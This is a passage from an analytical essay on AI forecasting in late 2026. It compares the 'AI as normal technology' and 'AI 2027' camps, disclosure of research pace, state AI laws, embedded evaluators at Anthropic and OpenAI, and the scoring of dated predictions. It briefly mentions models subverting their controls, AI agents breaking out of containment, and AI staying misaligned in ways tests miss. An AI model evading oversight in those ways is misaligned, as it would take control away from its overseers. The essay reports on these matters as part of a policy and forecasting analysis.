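Companies have several reasons to keep this information secret. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its research pace, it said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Such secrecy can also serve the public, because if people worry that AI is advancing too fast, publishing research methods that speed up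 every developer would make the problem worse.

A company can often disclose its pace of progress without disclosing its methods. Anthropic let METR publish the estimate that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast, and OpenAI published years of data on its pretraining loss. Neither disclosure reveals how to build a better model. The details needed to judge what happens next are harder to disclose. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders have to take METR's conclusion on trust.

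Companies can also choose the wording that suits them. Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of 2, while the company's private central estimate was only just below 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may also release information selectively to attract investors, which would give them reason to exaggerate.

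### What the rules require

The main rules for leading AI developers concern safety, and deal with research automation only indirectly.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Most relevant duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use; send the state summaries of risk assessments |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary, but helps companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act | Assess and report serious risks from models sold in the EU |
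| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| Mandatory reports on research automation | Proposal only | Disclose the pace of research or AI's share of it |

SB 53 comes closest to covering a hidden acceleration. It requires large developers to assess whether their internal use of a model could cause a catastrophe, including by the model escaping human control. They send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public doesn't see the summaries. A company that had doubled its research speed but saw no catastrophic risk in this would not have to report the doubling.

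The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that threshold, so the law's duties on internal use may not apply to them. As algorithms improve, a threshold based on training computation will miss increasingly capable models.

Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that SB 53 and the EU code did little to make research automation visible. They add that the EU's AI Act may not cover models used internally outside the EU, where the leading American companies do most of their research. The Illinois audits could help if auditors examine internal use, but they are more than a year away.

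SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. This could matter a great deal in an extreme case, because most whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, and secretly automating research is legal. Congress could also act without a new law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks lawmakers should ask for METR's full report.

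### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators currently provide more information about the pace of research than legally required disclosures do. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment of Anthropic occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The evaluators saw data on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models, but Lorica notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

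In October Anthropic announced broader access for six METR researchers. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the earlier assessment of research pace, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. If the narrower terms apply to METR's next such assessment, the public should see more of the evidence.

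OpenAI's program is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire as the organizations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. It doesn't list the pace of research as a subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

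The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors disclose them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but a delay would make a warning about fast-moving research less useful. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

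Altman had promised employee-level access in September. Many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes both the program and the choice of assessors, because nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

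Voluntary access gives companies a lot of influence over evaluators. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received data on trends in the companies' pace of progress. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. If a company whose research was speeding up dangerously could leave unnoticed, a reassuring report on those that stayed would be weak evidence about the industry.

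### How much warning would the public get?

Anthropic's speed-up is the best test so far of how quickly outsiders learn about changes inside an AI company. METR dates the start of the faster trend to October 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up. METR's independent estimate followed on November 5, about 13 months after the trend changed. METR published it a week after finishing the work, and AP (2026) reported the finding the same day. Most of the delay came earlier, partly because it takes months of data to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good model, and partly because METR didn't start its assessment until August.

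Warnings about particular models can also take months to reach the public. METR's judgment that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold became public almost four months later.

The public would therefore probably learn of another gradual speed-up at Anthropic within several months, now that evaluators are inside the company. At OpenAI, detection would depend mostly on whether the company keeps publishing its pretraining loss. For other developers, outsiders would have to wait for the company to disclose the change or release a much better model. This much warning would be enough for a transition that took several years.

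It would not be enough for a speedup as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, in which the progress multiplier rises from 4 in March 2027 to 10 in June and 50 in September. A 13-month delay would be more than twice as long as that entire rise. Even if companies reported every three months and took a month to prepare each report, the public might not learn the March figure until July, when research would already be moving more than twice as fast as reported.

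## What has each side committed to in advance?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made few dated predictions, and most of their deadlines are decades away. The *AI 2027* group has published many dates, and a few have already passed. The two camps also made joint predictions in November 2025. AI's results in mathematics have since contradicted one of these, on its most natural reading.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

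In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI is normal technology" a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. Of the three, only the prediction can be shown wrong by a specific date.

The main prediction of the normal technology view is that large effects will take decades. In his July 2026 keynote in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan puts the reorganization of work a couple of decades away. The prediction could be proved wrong early, if most firms finish reorganizing within five years, but nobody can confirm it before the 2040s.

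The nearest year Narayanan and Kapoor have made a prediction about is 2027. When the *AI 2027* group asked them what that year would look like, they said it would be much like 2025, according to their guide in AI as Normal Technology. The group then asked about 2035 and 2045, but Narayanan and Kapoor declined to give scenarios because they think this kind of forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview. Output and total employment in late 2026 fit their answer about 2027, although they didn't specify what changes would make a year count as different.

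The longest deadline is in the joint statement by Kapoor and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, to about 2075. They didn't say how many jobs count as "many", so AI would have to overtake people in nearly every occupation before everyone agreed that the prediction had failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest commitment is that strong AGI deployed within a decade, by November 2035, would refute their view. Recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong but wouldn't refute their view by itself, and Narayanan told O'Reilly that he doesn't expect it to be an exception to the usual slow diffusion.

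### Can AI beat human forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

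Neither prediction has a deadline, but the first is already being tested. Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won.

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
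|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

Other contests give AI slightly better results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on the institute's own benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that AI couldn't compete with the best people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*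 (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. Researchers don't yet know how well AI handles other questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

AI matching human forecasters casts some doubt on the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the prediction was that AI wouldn't outperform them. Narayanan and Kapoor also had a reason to expect a tie, since they think good human teams already get close to the irreducible error, the part of the future that nobody can predict from the available data. If they are right, AI should catch up with those teams and then stop improving. If the AI team beat the professionals by a clear margin for several seasons, the prediction would be wrong.

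"AI as Normal Technology" counts people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. This leaves a loophole in its prediction about forecasting, because a human team that copied an AI's forecasts could never fall far behind the AI. A fair test therefore has to limit people to the "simple automated tools" in the original prediction.

The prediction about persuasion is harder to check. A direct experiment would have to talk its participants into harming themselves.

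### The *AI 2027* group's dates

*AI 2027* depicts AI progressing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Not all of its writers considered this the most likely outcome. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, even though any particular detailed story is unlikely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by publication. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying.

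They have since moved their medians both earlier and later. The first two rows below come from the joint statement. The others come from Kokotajlo (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and concern an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Milestone and date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Thomas Larsen |
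|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI, April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Strong AGI, November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Automated Coder, about January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| Automated Coder, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |

The April revision followed faster growth in METR's time horizons, but part of it came from a change in Kokotajlo's judgment about the target. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one.

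The AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, tried a less arbitrary target in its delayed second-quarter update. It starts with coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers, and assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or roughly spring 2028. The date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody knows well. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the result is about 44 months. If it is 4, as an Anthropic staff survey found in April, the result is about 13 months.

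The project's forecasters found that METR's time horizons and AI company revenue gave dates similar to those from coding uplift, which made them somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the target values for all three methods. They say they did their best not to look at the results first.

A median is also hard to prove wrong. Even if Lifland's mid-2030 median is well judged, the milestone has a 50% chance of coming later. An observer would need many such forecasts, or one extreme outcome, to assess his forecasting.

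### How the group grades itself

The group compares the real pace of AI with the scenario's. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By the second-quarter update the figure was 70–90%. A different pace moves every later event:

new date = April 2025 + months from April 2025 to the event in the scenario ÷ pace

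| Real pace | Start of takeoff (January 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (December 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't show that AI sped up by that much, because the group dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the second calculation. The figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 58–66% when it averages over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% over individual predictions.

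Some individual predictions did well. The scenario predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind the leading American ones, and the project's update puts the real gap at about seven months. It also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The scenario's clearest miss is its prediction that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and give priority to acquiring computing power. The project thinks it would have heard if this had happened. It says its biggest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey it used. The scenario's leading company also had better security than Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have now.

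Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, "What 2026 looks like", which he wrote in 2021 about the following five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but Kokotajlo conceded to one of them that its predictions about social effects had mostly pointed in the wrong direction. The social predictions matter most for judging whether AI is a normal technology.

### Newman's two scenarios

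The software engineer Steve Newman took neither side. In early 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* set out the slowest and fastest futures Newman could defend. Newman defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including newly created jobs.

In the slow scenario, AI gets very good at well-defined problems with clear answers but remains weak elsewhere. By 2035 it has disrupted some companies and job markets without drastically changing the overall order. In the fast scenario, AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, though Newman finds it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

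Newman expected the fast path to show major progress on many indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

| Indicator of the fast scenario | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning reaches superhuman scores on very hard tests and spreads beyond mathematics and coding | First half met, second half unclear |
| AI handles work that doesn't fit in a chat session | Partly: the best agents complete about a fifth of varied freelance projects |
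| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and resists trickery | Weak: Narayanan's team found that reliability rose only 5–10 percentage points over about two years |
| People widely adopt agents for long tasks | Partly: 40% of large companies are scaling them up, but only 22% of smaller ones |
| Larger models still bring broad improvements | Met |
| Spending on data centers grows geometrically | Met |
| A fundamentally new technique arrives each year, such as one for continuous learning | Doubtful: in a July test, AI still struggled to learn from experience |

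By Newman's standard, AI isn't clearly on the fast path, but in some respects it has progressed faster than the slow scenario. In that scenario, commentators are still announcing "the Year of the Agent" well after 2030. Companies today already use agents for much of their programming.

In Newman's slow scenario, AI also speeds up the work of AI researchers "by only a factor of two". Overall progress at Anthropic has sped up by about that much, but Cotra estimates that researchers there have become perhaps ten times as productive. Newman's figure refers to researchers' work, not overall progress, so Cotra's estimate would rule out the scenario if correct.

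### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra thinks people who expect powerful AI within a few years need to define it precisely, because changing the definition can double or triple their median estimate of how long it will take to arrive. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a sector's output if everyone in it stopped working.

| Milestone | Definition | Cotra's timing for AI research |
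|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone can still produce something | Within a couple of years, or possibly already |
| Parity | Removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people | A couple of years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would increase output | Within a year of parity |

No major sector has ever reached adequacy, meaning that it could keep running without human workers. Tractors, for example, would stop if every farmer stopped working. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner only hinders a computer.

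Cotra applies the same three milestones to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, making six in all. The production milestones come later because AI and robots would have to master a huge range of physical work. A related milestone is an AI population that could keep running and copying itself if every human died. Cotra wrote in another Planned Obsolescence post, at the start of 2026, that this was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

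The Automated Coder milestone is parity for software engineering at a single company. Both milestones are hard to observe because no company will dismiss its engineers to see what happens, so outsiders would have to rely on estimates. Adequacy is even harder to observe, since nobody would hand research over to an AI that could barely make progress. A self-sufficient AI population would be easier to observe because it would need automated mines and chip factories that people could inspect.

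### Scoring the joint predictions

Kapoor and colleagues made the following predictions in November 2025. The statement also contains policy recommendations, which can't come true or fail.

| Joint prediction | Deadline | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | Strained |
| AI can't work autonomously for long periods | Until strong AGI | Strained |
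| AI spreads fairly gradually through the economy | Until strong AGI | Holding |
| Most existing benchmarks saturate | Next few years | On course |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Can't fail as worded |
| Strong AGI probably doesn't arrive | Before 2029 | Holding |
| The world looks basically as it did, and people do most jobs | Early 2029 | Holding |
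| AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Failed in mathematics, on a plain reading |
| AI remains misaligned, often in ways that tests miss | None | Holding |
| AI matters at least as much as the internet | None | Too vague to score |

Developments in software and AI research have made the first two predictions harder to defend. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast. That may or may not be "dramatic", but Anthropic's own safety policy uses that word for a doubling. Cursor's week-long web browser project suggests that agents can work for a long time without being able to do the job well.

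Both camps wrote that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI in 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. That wording protects the forecast, because it would also be compatible with AI booking every flight perfectly. The *AI 2027* group expects developers to fix such errors, probably within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

### Has AI discovered new science?

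Both camps thought AI would probably be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so that a list of logical conditions is satisfied. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

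More results followed in November. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes Anthropic's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, followed by a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof of the conjecture later the same day. A computer can calculate the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid of numbers with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a polynomial in *n*. The conjecture holds that this is impossible for the permanent, another quantity calculated from the same grid.

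Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c*. A polynomial *n^k* equals exp(*k* × log *n*), so the new bound eventually exceeds every polynomial.

In September 2026, AI solved an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for such a solution was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

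Whether Claude's discovery of the 3-SAT algorithm counts as "independently" discovering "science" depends on whether independence includes choosing the question. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and make sense of the results, so AI hasn't shown that kind of independence. But a graduate student gets credit for solving a problem that a supervisor suggested, and by that standard Claude's discovery qualifies.

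Mathematics also differs from most science because it needs no experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof. AI does much worse on research that needs experiments and that a computer can't check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* examines two cases of agents doing research that is harder to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor et al. see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work, and plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

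The joint prediction has therefore failed for mathematics and theoretical computer science, but not clearly for experimental science. Its wording doesn't distinguish them.

Both sides got this wrong, but the error counts more against Narayanan and Kapoor. The *AI 2027* group wrote that it agreed "only barely" with the expectations for 2029, since it considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible. When AI made discoveries early, it departed from those expectations in the direction of the group's own scenario. Narayanan said in his July keynote that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that mark great human discoveries. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, but the autumn's results were much broader.

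These results are only limited evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. Neither side gave a probability in advance. If the *AI 2027* group had put the chance of such results by the end of 2026 at 30%, and Narayanan and Kapoor had put it at 10%, the results would triple the odds in the group's favor. That would move someone from 50% to 75% confidence in the group's view. The results also concern AI's abilities, not how fast society uses them. AI can practice mathematics without contact with the outside world, as AlphaZero did with chess, so fast progress there is the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor's theory can most easily accommodate.

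### How other forecasters did

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects predictions from AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events) and the public. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and several others with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
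| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

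Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

The five misses in the table are closer to one large error than to five independent ones. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who forecast this way would have been too low on every measure that depends on AI's abilities.

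Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People who underestimated AI's abilities could still predict its economic effects correctly, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies.

Another fast forecast has a more mixed record. The 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. The scorecard also lists in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which neither main camp has done as systematically.

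Public bets have similar advantages. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their odds of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which should at least double an observer's odds that Yudkowsky's view was better on this question.

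Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, made a larger bet in December 2024 that is still open. They listed ten difficult tasks, including writing Pulitzer-caliber books. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage breaks even on average only if AI has about a 91% chance of meeting that threshold.

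### Which commitments can fail?

| Commitment | Deadline | Precise enough to fail? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor: reorganizing work takes decades | About 2046 | Only if change is very fast | On track |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: 2027 looks much like 2025 | End of 2027 | Partly | On track for the economy |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: people outperform AI in many jobs | About 2075 | Only in an extreme case | Open |
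| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI doesn't meaningfully beat trained forecasters | None | Yes, once both sides agree on a margin | Close to a tie |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: nobody deploys strong AGI | November 2035 | Mostly | Open |
| *AI 2027*: China consolidates its AI projects | Mid-2026 | Yes | Missed |
| *AI 2027*: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | Yes | Exceeded |
| *AI 2027*: takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence | End of 2027 | Yes | Probably late |
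| Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 (April 2026 forecast) | Weakly | Open |
| Newman: no AGI without several lucky breakthroughs | End of 2028 | Partly | Open |
| Cotra: self-sufficient AI population more likely than not | Early 2036 | Weakly | Open |

The *AI 2027* group has made more commitments that could clearly turn out wrong than Narayanan and Kapoor have, and it has published the ones that did. Narayanan and Kapoor made one very large commitment, about strong AGI, and mostly avoided dates elsewhere. They think people who disagree even about the present should first measure it better, because otherwise nobody can settle the predictions.

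### Room to explain away a miss

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), Aaronson complained about people who name a warning sign, watch it arrive and then name another. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, even skeptical computer scientists would have agreed to worry once AI agents broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, but because that agreement was informal, anyone can deny having made it.

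Written predictions are harder to disown, but people can still interpret them in different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as almost tautological for people who share their assumptions. Because its core is an account of causes, an observer could explain a fast change in one industry by saying that the barriers there happened to be low. In the keynote, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. With that condition, the framework can't be wrong about the period before a discontinuity, and it doesn't predict when one might come.

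Because they define strong AGI as a property of an AI system together with its environment, they could also deny that a system in a laboratory qualifies, however capable it is. This matters less after deployment, when the economic results would be visible. They have written that if they are wrong, they will more likely be wrong wholesale than slightly, so they don't plan to retreat gradually.

The *AI 2027* group can avoid being proved wrong mainly by adjusting the pace. It can treat any delay as progress at a lower percentage of the scenario's pace and move the predicted dates back accordingly. Kokotajlo does recognize that events could instead veer off in a different direction entirely, but he doesn't say how slow progress would have to be to count against the scenario on its own. Someone could still describe the scenario as right but slow at 40% of its pace, which would put superintelligence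 in late 2031.

In its second-quarter update, the group also made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. It admits that it had been unclear about this before and that some members had already been assuming this condition. The condition makes the forecasts more useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down. But if governments did slow it down and there was no Automated Coder by 2030, the group could blame the policy, and nobody could check what would have happened without it.

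## Why do the same observations fit both futures?

In July 2025, researchers from both sides attended the CSET workshop on automated AI research. Kapoor was there, as were Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, who later brought the two camps together for their joint statement. Kapoor and colleagues recall that over two days they tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near term. To their surprise they found none, although they disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

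If both sides expect roughly the same next few years, most of what happens in those years can't show which of them is right.

### How each view absorbs contrary evidence

Toner and colleagues sort the strong views at the workshop into two clusters. Under one view, AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people in every field. Under the other, progress is slower and levels off while AI still falls short of people in some important areas. Each view includes assumptions about why events will return to the predicted path, whatever happens in the meantime.

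At the time of the workshop, for example, the best models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress can blame the software that connects the model to the computer and predict that performance will jump once developers improve it.

Good news about AI also fits both futures. Someone who expects fast progress can point to the growing share of research tasks that AI does, and argue that this will speed up the automation of the rest. Someone who expects slow progress can reply that AI is taking the easy tasks first, the ones that people can describe precisely and grade with little effort. In that case, rapid automation only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner. Until it does, nobody can tell whether there is one.

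Both habits were still common in late 2026. When Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its work, some readers saw signs of an intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied in September that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He pointed out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

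The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. A reader who used AI at work every day objected that they saw no sign of it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Someone who attributes today's disappointing results to missing abilities can still expect rapid change once developers supply them.

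*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides each claim about imminent superintelligence into two parts: the direction of change, and its speed and scale. Most news about AI concerns direction: AI does more research, passes harder tests and enters more workplaces. Both sides predict all of that, so only evidence about speed and scale can show which side is right.

### A common sign and a rare one

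Bayes' rule, which multiplies an observer's odds by the ratio of two probabilities, also covers signs that fail to appear. With *p* as the probability of a sign under a discontinuous transition and *q* as its probability under normal technology, the ratio is:

if it happens: *p* ÷ *q*

if it doesn't happen: (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

The table applies the rule to two possible observations, using illustrative probabilities and an observer who starts at 50%.

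| | A leading benchmark saturates by the end of 2028 | The US economy grows more than 10% in a year by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under a discontinuous transition (*p*) | 95% | 50% |
| Probability under normal technology (*q*) | 90% | 0.1% |
| Ratio if it happens | 1.06 | 500 |
| Observer's new probability | 51% | 99.8% |
| Ratio if it doesn't happen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Observer's new probability | 33% | 33% |

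The saturated benchmark barely changes the observer's estimate, while growth above 10% nearly settles the question. The US economy did grow that fast in some years of the 1930s and 1940s, so the 0.1% figure holds only if the observer excludes years of war or recovery from a slump.

If neither happened, the observer would lower their probability by the same amount in each case. They would know about the benchmark at the end of 2028, but would have to wait until 2040 to be sure about growth.

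### Why the decisive signs come late

Both sides expect AI to take over tasks one at a time until strong AGI is close, while people move on to other tasks and something else slows the overall process. Observations from this period are therefore about equally likely in either future. Curves that later diverge also look alike early in adoption, when they are still low. The two futures differ most in national output and employment, which change last.

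The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) examines what evidence would resolve three of the main disputes.

| Dispute | What fits both sides | What might separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Can existing methods produce AI that does most valuable work? | Benchmark scores keep rising | Whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly new kinds of problem |
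| How fast would such AI change the economy? | People take up AI quickly, with little effect on national statistics so far | Perhaps only watching far more capable systems meet real barriers to adoption |
| How fast will AI improve once it does AI research? | AI does more of the research | Whether progress accelerates as AI's share of the research rises |

The share of research that is automated, in the third row, could rise even if progress stays steady. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more automation just to keep up their current pace, because further progress gets harder.

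They also doubt that governments can always wait for the evidence before acting. If AI reaches human level in the late 2020s, officials may have to make their most important decisions before any of these disputes is resolved.

### What economists expect if AI improves rapidly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) provides good evidence on how much of the economic dispute would remain if a capability indicator settled how fast AI was improving. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Chicago Fed and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took people eight hours on average.

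Participants considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all of the freelance software jobs that take a person five days; drive a taxi anywhere people can | 47.4% |
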